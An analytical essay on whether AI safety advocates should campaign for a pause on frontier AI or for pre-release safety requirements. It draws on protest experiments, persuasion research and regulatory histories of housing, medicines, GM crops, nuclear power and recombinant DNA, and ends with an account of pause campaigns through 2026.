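Campaigns for a pause and for safety requirements differ mainly in their demands, since both can hold lawful rallies. Simpson and colleagues found no significant effect of a radical demand on support for the moderate group in either experiment. They suspect that the public learns more from activists' actions than from their stated demands.

This is inconclusive evidence against the idea that a pause campaign helps by contrast. The closest comparison to the AI case is between the two rows of the table with moderate tactics. Support for the moderate group was 0.22 points higher after a radical demand in one experiment and 1.75 points higher in the other. If the four groups of participants were about equal in size, the margins of error are roughly 0.29 and 3.8 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of radical tactics. The radical and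 moderate demands also differed less than the radical and moderate tactics did. In the climate experiment, the radical demand raised participants' ratings of how radical the group's agenda was by 26 points, while the radical tactics raised ratings of how radical its tactics were by 46.

Support for the animal rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it made the radical demand to end all use of animals. Radical tactics caused about half that drop. Advocates of a pause would probably lose less support, because a pause doesn't require people to change what they eat and most Americans tell pollsters they would accept one. But if the public doesn't find a pause very radical, demanding one also won't make other proposals look much more moderate.

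These results also differ from what AI safety advocates want, which is votes for a law. Support for the moderate organisation rose, as did willingness to act on its behalf in the climate experiment, but support for climate policies didn't measurably change.

Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about one group straight after the other. No one in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the two groups were really the same, as AI companies probably would if advocates asked for a strict proof requirement.

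### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

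Social Change Lab, the research organisation behind the surveys, reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, the more their support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise, by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of awareness.

That is a very small effect. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if the coefficient is in scale points, the protests would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. The study also had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit overlapped with the protests. The summit might have led people who follow the news closely both to hear more about Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit explained the pattern, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil would also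 have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it didn't. This reply is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than randomisation would provide.

Awareness of Just Stop Oil had a slightly negative relationship with support for climate policies, though it was not statistically significant. The result also gives no reason to expect that a radical group will help to pass a law.

The study is also mostly about tactics. The question sheet, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, lists policies that matched the demands of both organisations, such as ending new oil and gas licences. Friends of the Earth may have gained support because it had similar demands but didn't block a motorway. A group campaigning for a pause and one campaigning for safety requirements would instead have similar tactics and different demands.

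### Conflicting results

A much larger experiment found no benefit even from radical tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered survey of 8,001 French citizens, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. They didn't increase support for a more moderate group.

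Other experiments found less damage. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists' image but not support for the wider movement. Philippe Joly's survey experiment on obstructive protests likewise found that people disliked the tactics but didn't significantly change their view of the goals. The experiments make it fairly clear that disruption hurts the group responsible, but their results differ on whether it helps or harms anyone else.

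The effect may depend on people's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers' baseline predicted. Articles in right-leaning outlets did too, but comments there became less favourable. None of these patterns lasted over longer periods.

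People who comment on news sites aren't typical voters, and Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. But if the German pattern held for AI in the United States, a pause campaign might raise support for the requirement in one party and lower it in the other. That could make it harder to pass a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Asking for more first

Campaigners often describe the hoped-for contrast as shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* objects that Joseph Overton, after whom it is named, wanted advocates to persuade people that an idea was good and then enact it. Using an extreme idea to make another look reasonable is closer to a cinema selling an enormous drink so that the medium seems sensible.

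Proposing an extreme policy may still increase support for a moderate one. In survey experiments on other issues in American politics, people who saw an extreme proposal considered a milder one on the same side more centrist and were more likely to support it. Because these experiments varied the proposals, they are more relevant to AI policy than experiments on blockades, and they are the best evidence that advocates need to campaign for both a pause and pre-release safety requirements. But participants compared the policies in a questionnaire, without seeing months of advertising from an industry that opposed both.

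A related method, called door-in-the-face, relies on people refusing a large first request. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take some of the young people to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with about 17% of students who heard only the smaller request.

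Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021) and found similar rates of agreement. FORRT's replication database entry, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists this as the only replication and counts it as successful. So the effect seems real, at least for small favours that one person asks of another.

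The usual explanation is that the person asking seems to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return. In another of Cialdini's experiments, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. The explanation therefore fits the AI case badly, because different organisations usually back the pause and the requirements, and a pause group that keeps demanding a pause hasn't conceded anything. A single organisation could ask for a pause and then settle for requirements, but it would have to be willing to drop its demand for a pause.

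Legislators also differ from students on a campus. A legislator who refuses a pause can spend months hearing from party leaders, donors and companies before voting on anything milder, and any feeling of obligation will probably have faded by then. Companies can use the same tactic by demanding no regulation and then offering to accept voluntary standards. And if moderates condemn the pause to show that they aren't against technology, as Leicht thought they might, they may feel free to reject pre-release safety requirements as well.

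Even between individuals, door-in-the-face works better on promises than on actions. According to Medical Xpress (2012), a review by the communication researcher Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that it gets people to agree to a request but is far less successful at getting them to hand over money. The political equivalent might be a senator who praises safety testing in an interview but doesn't vote for it.

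### Tests of AI safety messages

Researchers tested several messages about AI in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly compared reasons for concern rather than demands. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a preregistered randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The trial measured how willing people were to act after learning about different harms from AI, and extinction motivated them least.

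The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a similar result from a message test with 1,063 respondents. Threats to jobs and children motivated people most, and existential risk motivated them least in every demographic group. This is a problem for both pause campaigners who lead with extinction and advocates who give the same reason for safety requirements. Either group could talk about jobs and children instead, but a law written to address those concerns might do little about catastrophic risk.

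Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more relevant to the choice of policy. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The most effective story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. It built support for safety guardrails in all the groups. But these were focus groups without random assignment, so they can't show whether the same story would have built as much support for a pause.

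*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. It has a similar limitation, because all of them had chosen to attend and there was no control group.

None of these tests compares a demand for a pause with a demand for safety requirements, and no randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

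### An experiment on the two demands

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a format that would suit the missing experiment. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", emphasised large-scale dangers so that the researchers could check whether a single reading session changed opinions at all.

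For the two demands, everyone could read about a group campaigning for a strict law, under which no company may release a frontier model until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. Beforehand, the researchers would randomly assign each person to read about one of these:

- a group that holds lawful rallies for a weak law on reporting test results
- a group that holds lawful rallies for a conditional pause
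- a group that demands the same pause and blockades company offices

If people who had read about rallies for a pause supported the strict law more than people who had read about rallies for reporting, the demand for a pause alone would have helped. Comparing the rallies for a pause with the blockades would isolate the effect of tactics. Half of each group could also read a company's statement that the strict law is a pause under another name, to test whether opponents can reduce support for the law by associating it with a pause.

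The researchers should ask about the law itself as well as the group behind it, and ask again a month later. They would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a comparison needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people. For the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found for radical tactics, *n* is 800. If demands had half as much effect, it would be 3,200, which might be too expensive for a small advocacy group but not for a large funder.

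This would still only measure public opinion. To test the effect on state legislators, the two campaigns could work together and randomly choose which offices hear the demand for a pause before the request for safety requirements and which hear it afterwards. The researchers could then compare how many legislators in each group agreed to sponsor the safety bill. Staff in different offices talk to one another, which would make the comparison less reliable, but sponsoring a bill is much closer to what advocates need than a rating on a seven-point scale.

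## Historical comparisons with other technologies and with housing

Experiments follow people's opinions for minutes or weeks, but a campaign for a law can take decades. Past campaigns are weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments, but they show what happened after the law passed. Five that are relevant to Clare's proposal concern English housebuilding, American medicines, genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, American nuclear power, and recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms.

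| Case | Main demand | Resulting rule | Who had to make the case | What happened to development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English housing | Control over where and how people build | Permission for most building, 1947 | Landowners had to apply, but councils had to justify refusals | Continued, in fewer places |
| US medicines | Safer and cheaper drugs | Evidence of safety (1938) and effectiveness (1962) | Manufacturer | Continued, probably more slowly |
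| GM crops in Europe | No GM crops or food | Approval law (1990), then stricter rules (2001–2003) | Applicant | No approvals for about five years, and little growing since |
| US nuclear power | Anything from better safety to no plants | Separate licences to build and to operate | Applicant | No permits for new reactors from 1978 to 2012 |
| Recombinant DNA | A delay to certain experiments | Safety guidelines, 1976 | Researchers, for riskier work | Short halt, then rapid growth |

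### English housing

Clare's model is the Campaign to Protect Rural England (CPRE), founded in 1926 as the Council for the Preservation of Rural England. He called it the most effective anti-housebuilding organisation in the UK and pointed out that it doesn't call itself "Pause Housebuilding".

CPRE's early demands fit this description. According to CPRE's *The early years*, its first chairman, the architect Guy Dawber, wanted to conserve the beauty of the countryside and to encourage "the right type of development". The main target was ribbon development, lines of new houses along main roads. CPRE's founders argued that these houses were ugly, and also wasteful because they were expensive to supply with water, sewers, lighting and police. Anyone who disagreed had to defend badly placed houses rather than houses in general.

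It took CPRE 21 years to get a strong national law. A 1932 Act accepted that planning should cover the countryside, and over the next four years the area under planning schemes grew from 7 million to almost 20 million acres. A 1935 Act let highway authorities control building within 220 feet of a road. As CPRE's *1941 – 1960* describes, the Town and Country Planning Act 1947 then made landowners apply to an elected local authority for the right to build. The weaker laws didn't prevent the stronger one. This is some evidence against the worry that a mild AI law would leave too little demand for a strict one.

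CPRE is describing its own achievements here, and its campaign wasn't the only cause. The 1947 Act came from a Labour government with a large majority that was extending state control over much of the economy. In 1929 the leaders of all three main parties had also endorsed CPRE's work in a joint letter to *The Times*. No AI safety group has had support close to that.

The Act also restricted building less than Clare's post implies. The UK completed more than 300,000 homes in 1953 and more than 400,000 in 1968. Output fell later, partly because councils stopped building on a large scale. Many economists blame planning for today's high house prices, but that harm built up over decades. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years need a law that works much faster.

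The burden of proof was lighter too. A landowner had to ask for permission but didn't have to prove that a new house would harm nobody. A council that refused had to give its reasons, and the applicant could appeal to a minister. In the 1980s, the government advised councils to presume in favour of development. Clare was therefore using the success of a fairly mild rule to argue for a much stricter one.

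CPRE sometimes opposed development outright. In 1946 it opposed the New Towns Bill, arguing that the country should make full use of depressed industrial areas and suitable bomb-damaged sites before building new towns on untouched countryside. It successfully opposed two towns planned for Cheshire that year. But it had also campaigned for bigger subsidies for rural housing, so it could credibly deny being against all building. An AI safety group could similarly support medical AI, for example, while opposing a particular training run.

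CPRE says its campaigns are a large part of the reason only 5% of England has been built on. If that is right, the campaigns achieved its founders' aim of protecting the countryside. CPRE never tried to stop housebuilding nationally, and housebuilding continued.

### American medicines

US drug law is the usual model for an AI approval regime. Starting in 1933, the FDA worked with Congress to replace a weak 1906 law, but the bills stalled against heavy resistance. In 1937, an untested liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Public outrage led Congress to pass a new law the next year, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

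However, delay still favoured the company. If the FDA didn't intervene within 60 days, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling the drug. FDA's *Part III* counts 13,000 applications by 1962, or about ten a week over 24 years. An overworked official could therefore let a drug onto the market by not finishing the review in time.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the agency, thought the clinical evidence was too thin and refused to approve the drug despite intense pressure from the company. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thousands of cases eventually appeared around the world, but the FDA found only 17 in the United States.

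Those 17 cases happened even though the FDA never approved the drug. The company had distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge. A rule about sales had kept the drug out of pharmacies but hadn't stopped the company from exposing people to it beforehand, and a release requirement for AI would leave a similar gap.

Congress closed the gap in October 1962 with a law that ended approval by default, so the FDA had to approve a new drug before a company could sell it. The law also gave the FDA closer control over clinical trials and, with some exceptions, required patients' informed consent. Margaret Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, said the change meant that the agency was no longer a "helpless bystander". That slightly understates the FDA's power under the old law, which Kelsey had used to keep thalidomide off the market, though a less stubborn official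 might not have done so.

Companies also had to show that their drugs worked. The FDA reviewed the new drugs it had let through under the old rules, from 1938 to 1962, and found that about a third were ineffective. This is an unusually good measure of how much a weak requirement can miss, although it measures effectiveness rather than safety.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on high drug prices in 1959, and his bill included price controls. Congress dropped those and kept the testing rules, which the thalidomide disaster had made much harder to oppose. Legislators might do the opposite with an AI safety bill, keeping the provisions on jobs or child safety and dropping those on catastrophic risk.

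Drug development continued under the stricter law, though probably more slowly. The FDA acknowledges two decades of debate over whether Americans waited longer for new medicines than people in other countries. Some economists argued that the law sharply reduced the number of new drugs, while its defenders replied that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Companies kept applying because they could run controlled trials and often pass. AI developers can't do the same for catastrophic risks, so the same burden of proof might be much harsher for them.

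### GM crops in Europe

Europe's experience with GM crops is the clearest example of an approval law turning into a moratorium. The European Community, now part of the European Union, adopted the law in 1990. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) describes the approval procedure. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one member state, which assessed the risks. If another state objected, a committee of all the governments voted. If the committee couldn't agree, the decision went to the Council, where the governments' ministers met. Officials could approve a product only if they concluded that it posed no risk to health or the environment. The law set no time limit for the whole procedure.

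At first few people cared about GM food. Charlie Harrison's case study for the EA Forum, *Go Mobilize*, describes how quickly this changed. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM products rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The first GM crops arrived in March 1996, during the outbreak of mad cow disease, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. Mad cow disease and Dolly made people more suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing, though neither was related to GM food.

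Campaigners openly attacked GM technology, calling its products "Frankenfoods" and Monsanto, the leading company, "Monsatan". Some dressed as superheroes and took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others destroyed fields of experimental crops. Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland stopped using GM ingredients in March 1998. Other big European chains followed in the spring of 1999. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because sabotage had made them expensive to protect.

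The EC approved no new GM products after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to suspend new authorisations until the EC adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The voting rules help explain how five of the fifteen member states could block approvals. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes, which were weighted roughly by population. Any group with 26 votes could therefore block it, and these five countries had 30.

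If a blocked vote kept the Council from deciding within three months, the European Commission, the EC's executive, could approve the product itself, but in these years it didn't. Many applications never got that far, because governments kept asking companies for more information and companies had to update their applications when the law changed. Some products passed every earlier stage, but the national authority withheld its final consent.

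The EC denied that there was a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled against the EC in September 2006. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), summarises the panel's finding of a "general de facto moratorium" from June 1999 to August 2003. The moratorium was "general" because it applied to every pending application, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties. USTR, which represented one of the complainants, reports that the panel also found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual cases.

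Winning the case didn't help the companies much. Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested frames* that the panel imposed no sanctions and that GM foods were still not readily available in Europe four years later. The EC had started approving products again once the labelling rules were in place, but many shops didn't want to sell them. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. This is good evidence for Geoffrey Miller's view that stigma can restrain an industry more than regulation does.

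These events partly support Clare and partly contradict him. The opponents needed no new law to stop approvals, because the moderate 1990 law already let governments refuse or delay them. But governments used it this way only after pressure from a radical campaign that openly opposed the technology.

A single national AI regulator might be easier to speed up than Europe's procedure, which gave fifteen governments a chance to object. A US president, for example, could appoint an agency head who wanted to approve models quickly. Harrison also points out that the campaigners had allies in power, including Green parties in several governments. In 2023, he thought the lack of such allies was the main obstacle to a pause on AI.

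The moratorium was also probably a mistake. The scientific consensus is that the GM foods on sale are as safe as conventional ones, and Harrison agreed in the comments that Europe had regulated them too heavily. An approval regime can therefore keep out safe products for years when the public distrusts them. Someone who thinks frontier AI is far more dangerous than GM food may accept such delays, but a regulator that blocks dangerous models may block safe ones too.

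### American nuclear power

A US company traditionally needed a construction permit to build a nuclear reactor and an operating licence to run it. At both stages, it had to show that the plant would be safe enough. An AI regime with one check before training and another before release would be much like this.

Opponents of nuclear power disagreed about what to demand, as AI safety advocates do now. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that emergency cooling systems might fail and pressed for stricter standards. The Clamshell Alliance opposed all nuclear plants, and in 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at its occupation of the Seabrook site in New Hampshire.

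Federal regulators issued no permit for a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the five years after 1973, and orders had nearly stopped before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. This timing makes the gap in permits a weaker example of regulation stopping a technology than people often assume. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and high interest rates made large projects very expensive. New safety rules added to the cost because they could force a company to redesign a half-built plant while it was paying interest on its loans.

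For most of those 34 years, regulators had no applications to reject. Companies may stop applying if they expect approval to be slow, expensive and uncertain, and outsiders will then find it hard to tell how much of the halt the rules caused. The same could happen with AI, although a company that expects enormous profits from its next model is less likely to give up than a utility that doesn't need more electricity.

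Existing plants kept running, and companies finished many that were already under construction. The number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990. A halt to new permits therefore took more than a decade to limit the size of the industry.

California tried something closer to Clare's proposal. Proposition 15 would have restricted nuclear plants, including existing ones, unless they met demanding conditions on safety and liability. Shortly before the vote in June 1976, the legislature passed milder laws as an alternative, and voters rejected the proposition by about two to one. One of the laws took what sounded like a reasonable precaution, forbidding new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste permanently. By the mid-2020s the United States still had no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel.

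California voters rejected a more radical measure, but a condition that nobody could meet still stopped new plants there for decades. This is the best example in the five histories of what Clare hoped to achieve. The radical proposal also seems to have helped, since legislators passed the condition partly to keep it from passing. However, falling demand would probably have stopped most of the new plants anyway.

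A requirement can also give a veto to people other than the regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident, federal rules required an evacuation plan for the area around each nuclear plant. Suffolk County, New York, decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to help plan for the new Shoreham plant. The plant's owner had spent about $6 billion on it but agreed in 1989 to close it, and it never operated commercially.

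U.S. nuclear plants probably became safer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because regulators required better operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The country has had no reactor accident as serious since. But utilities also built coal plants in place of some nuclear ones, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. A full assessment of any AI restriction would likewise have to count the harm from delaying useful systems.

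### Recombinant DNA

The only successful pause among the five began with the scientists doing the research. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. They worried most about experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about those that would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

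The letter also proposed a way to end the pause. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The NIH published its guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

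The NIH sorted recombinant DNA experiments by level of risk and let researchers proceed once they had adopted the precautions for that level, without requiring them to prove that recombinant DNA was safe. It prohibited a few kinds of experiment and required special review for others. Developers can already meet some similar rules for AI, such as a rule that they test a model for hacking ability only in a secure facility.

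A local pause followed the same course. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a group of residents studied it. In early 1977 the city let the work resume under safety rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The technology then grew quickly. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s as scientists became less worried, and in 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. No epidemic is known to have come from this research, but that doesn't show whether the precautions prevented one or the danger was always small.

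The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had a similar structure, but the 1974 pause affected fewer experiments, and there was almost no industry to lose money from it. The NIH could also withhold grants from researchers who ignored its guidelines. The AI letter asked rival companies to give up an advantage when nobody could punish those that refused. Asilomar's main lesson for pause campaigners is that a voluntary pause needs an agreed and achievable end point, and probably a funder or government that can enforce it.

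### Halts, pauses and disasters

The GM and California cases show that requirements can halt a technology without a formal ban. In both, people outside the company controlled whether it could meet the requirements. A GM company could supply all the data officials requested and still not get final approval, and a Californian utility couldn't build a national waste repository. Drug companies, by contrast, could run the trials themselves. An AI law is more likely to cause a halt if approval depends on an unsolved scientific problem or on the agreement of several independent bodies.

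A pause can also help bring about safety requirements. The 1974 letter led to the NIH guidelines, the Cambridge moratorium led to a local safety law, and the five European governments lifted their objections only gradually, after the EC had agreed stricter labelling rules. In each case the people who imposed the pause said roughly what they were waiting for. These cases count against treating the two AI demands as rivals and give some precedent for the "regulatory pause" that Alexander described. But a legislature might fail to agree on a safety standard and leave the pause in place.

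Regulation often followed disasters. The two drug laws came after deaths and birth defects, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island led to much stricter nuclear rules. But the public became alarmed about GM food without a disaster involving it, and the recombinant DNA researchers acted on a danger that was still hypothetical. Housing reform also happened without a sudden disaster, although it took two decades.

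The drug bills had been in Congress for years before the 1937 poisonings, so legislators had something to pass when the public demanded action. AI safety advocates who think a serious accident is likely might get more from a well-drafted bill than from a campaign timed for this year. People frightened by an accident may accept a pause they would have rejected before, so even if safety requirements are easier to win before an accident, they may not be the best demand to have ready.

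### Geopolitics and powerful companies

A commenter under Clare's post objected that housing has no significant geopolitical rivalry and that construction companies are much less powerful than AI companies. The commenter thought that AI, as the harder problem, might need a more radical message.

English history gives this objection some support. According to a University of Bristol history blog, CPRE grew increasingly concerned from late 1935 about the armed forces' demand for land for airfields, training camps and factories, when few laws protected the countryside. In 1938 the government appointed Patrick Abercrombie, one of CPRE's founders, to advise on where to put the new sites. When national security was at stake, campaigners could influence where the government built but had little hope of stopping it.

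US naval reactors and weapons plants were also exempt from the licensing that civilian power stations needed. While Western scientists were following the guidelines on recombinant DNA, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that applied genetic engineering to biological weapons. Governments would probably want military exemptions from an AI approval regime, which might cover some of the most dangerous uses. They would also want exemptions from a pause, so both campaigns face this problem.

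The GM case is more encouraging for advocates on corporate power. Monsanto had a market value of over $25 billion and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but it still lost. Harrison judged in 2023 that AI companies were probably not spending much more on lobbying about AI than biotech companies had spent in the late 1990s. He warned that this might change quickly, and the value he used for OpenAI, about $30 billion, is now far out of date. However, GM companies needed supermarkets and shoppers to accept their products. AI companies sell through many channels, and investors may support them through years of losses, so a consumer boycott would hurt them less.

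Harrison cites British climate policy as a harder case in which a radical demand helped. Extinction Rebellion demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, and the government then adopted a target of 2050. But official advisers had recommended the 2050 target, so the order of events doesn't show that the protests caused it.

### Naming the technology as the target

Another commenter argued that successful opponents of a technology have usually opposed it openly, citing GM crops, nuclear power and solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If this is right, Clare's softer message may give up something that made earlier campaigns work.

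The five cases fit this argument fairly well. Development stopped for longest in GM crops and nuclear power, where many opponents rejected the technology itself, and continued in housing and medicines, where campaigners asked for conditions. For people who want AI to stop, this pattern is a reason to say so. But for people who want safe progress, the drug laws are a better result than the GM moratorium.

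However, the message may not have caused the difference. People want houses and medicines, so a campaign against either would have failed. GM crops offered European shoppers slightly cheaper food at best, and nuclear plants produced the same electricity as other power stations. Campaigners probably attack a technology openly when the public has little to lose from stopping it. Many people now use AI every day, which makes it more like medicine, though a pause on new models would let them keep the products they already have.

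### The choice of cases

Anyone can support either side of this debate by choosing a historical case that fits. Clare chose housing, where campaigners asked for conditions, while his critics chose GM crops and nuclear power, where campaigners didn't. Harrison disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests and had tried to limit the effect on his work, but he also explained that he chose GM crops partly because, like AI at the time, they had caused no obvious disaster. That is a sensible reason, although someone who thought international rivalry mattered most would have chosen a different case.

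All five cases also ended in some restriction. Governments let companies sell asbestos, leaded petrol and DDT for decades before controlling them, and many other campaigns against new products failed so completely that few people remember them. Looking only at successes can make the wrong strategy seem better. Suppose 40 campaigns asked for safety requirements and 6 won, while 10 campaigns openly opposed a technology and 2 won. A historian who studied only the eight successful campaigns would find three times as many that asked for requirements, even though open opposition worked 20% of the time and asking for requirements only 15%.

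In a fairer study, researchers would choose the cases before looking at their outcomes. They might include every technology that faced an organised national campaign in the United States or Europe after 1900, and record what the campaigners asked for, how powerful the industry was, and whether development slowed. Because campaigners choose their demands partly based on what they think they can win, the researchers would also have to compare campaigns that faced similar odds at the start.

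## The record of campaigns for a pause

By early December 2026, more than three and a half years after the open letter that asked for a pause, no government had stopped frontier AI development. Campaigners had a bill before Congress that would stop it, and the heads of several leading companies had said they would like development to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their own training for a few weeks, though it isn't obvious that they did so because of the campaigns.

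### PauseAI

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, and the group held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, shortly before an AI safety summit in Seoul, its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries. The crowds were small, and about 20 people protested in London. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office.

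The 2025 protest called for much less than a pause. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a full account of its safety tests, and PauseAI said this broke a promise the company had made in Seoul. Two months later, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI's British branch making the same complaint. This may be the group's clearest success with politicians, and it came from asking a company to disclose its tests, the weakest kind of pre-release requirement. It supports Clare's view that such demands are easier to agree to, and suggests that a pause group can campaign for them without giving up its main demand.

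Another protester, Michaël Trazzi, came closer to getting a company to talk about stopping. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's office to get its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. His statement was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it didn't commit DeepMind to anything, and the hunger strike may not have been the reason he made it.

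### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute changed its demand in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence covers a narrower range of systems than the 2023 letter, but the prohibition would last until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, however long that took. The statement drew signatures from people who agree on little else, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

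The scientific condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, as Clare wanted for new models, so the statement combines the two demands. Its standard is harder to meet than a drug regulator's, because a developer with excellent evidence about its own system would still have to wait for most scientists and much of the public to agree. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

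Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both the letter and the statement in the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. In September he proposed banning superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. This is reasonable evidence that the campaigns influenced what legislators proposed, although Sanders had been criticising large technology companies for years and might have proposed other restrictions on them anyway.

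### The call to slow down

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he urged companies to increase AI capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

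Pacing is a weaker demand than pausing, because development continues. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others, and outside evaluators don't by themselves slow development. This was consistent with Amodei's position in February, when he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

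The companies' leaders had therefore accepted much of the campaigners' diagnosis, but not that they had a duty to stop. It is still harder for a senator to dismiss a slowdown as a fringe idea when the people running the companies say they want one. But each of them can sincerely say that everyone should slow down together and keep developing AI at full speed.

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". He seems to have used "superintelligence" as a grander name for AI in general, so the remark is better evidence that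 he opposes limits than that he has a considered view on building machines that outperform people.

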